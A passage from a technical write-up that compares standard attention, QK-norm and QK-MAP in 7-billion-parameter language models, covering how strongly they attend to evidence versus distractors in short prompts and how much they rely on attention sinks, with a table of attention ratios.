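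Multiplying the attention logits of a model with QK-norm by a factor that grows with log n would show whether sharper attention restores its scores at 64K. If it did, insufficient sharpness would be the likely cause of the low scores. If not, the weaker sinks or some other effect of normalisation would deserve more attention.

### Attention to evidence in short prompts

Tao and colleagues measured how strongly the last token of a question attends to relevant evidence compared with distractors in their 7-billion-parameter models. They averaged this ratio over all layers.

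| Prompt | Standard | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.338 |
| Two pieces | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.426 |
| Three pieces | 0.418 | 0.415 | 0.506 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.386 |

QK-norm had the lowest ratio in every row, although the gap to standard attention almost disappeared with three pieces of evidence. With one piece, QK-MAP's lead over QK-norm grew from 25% at 32 tokens to 85% at 600. However, these prompts are short, and the test measures attention rather than whether the answers are correct.

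In the same models, QK-norm did not consistently weaken sinks. At 32 tokens, the first token received 21.1% of the attention with QK-norm and 22.5% without it, but at 512 tokens it received 4.2% with QK-norm and 3.9% without it. Uniform attention would give it 12.7% and 1.3% at these lengths, so neither model had a strong sink on average. QK-MAP gave the first token the least attention at every length tested, yet it had the strongest contrast between evidence and distractors. A strong sink is therefore not necessary for focusing on relevant text, at least in short prompts.
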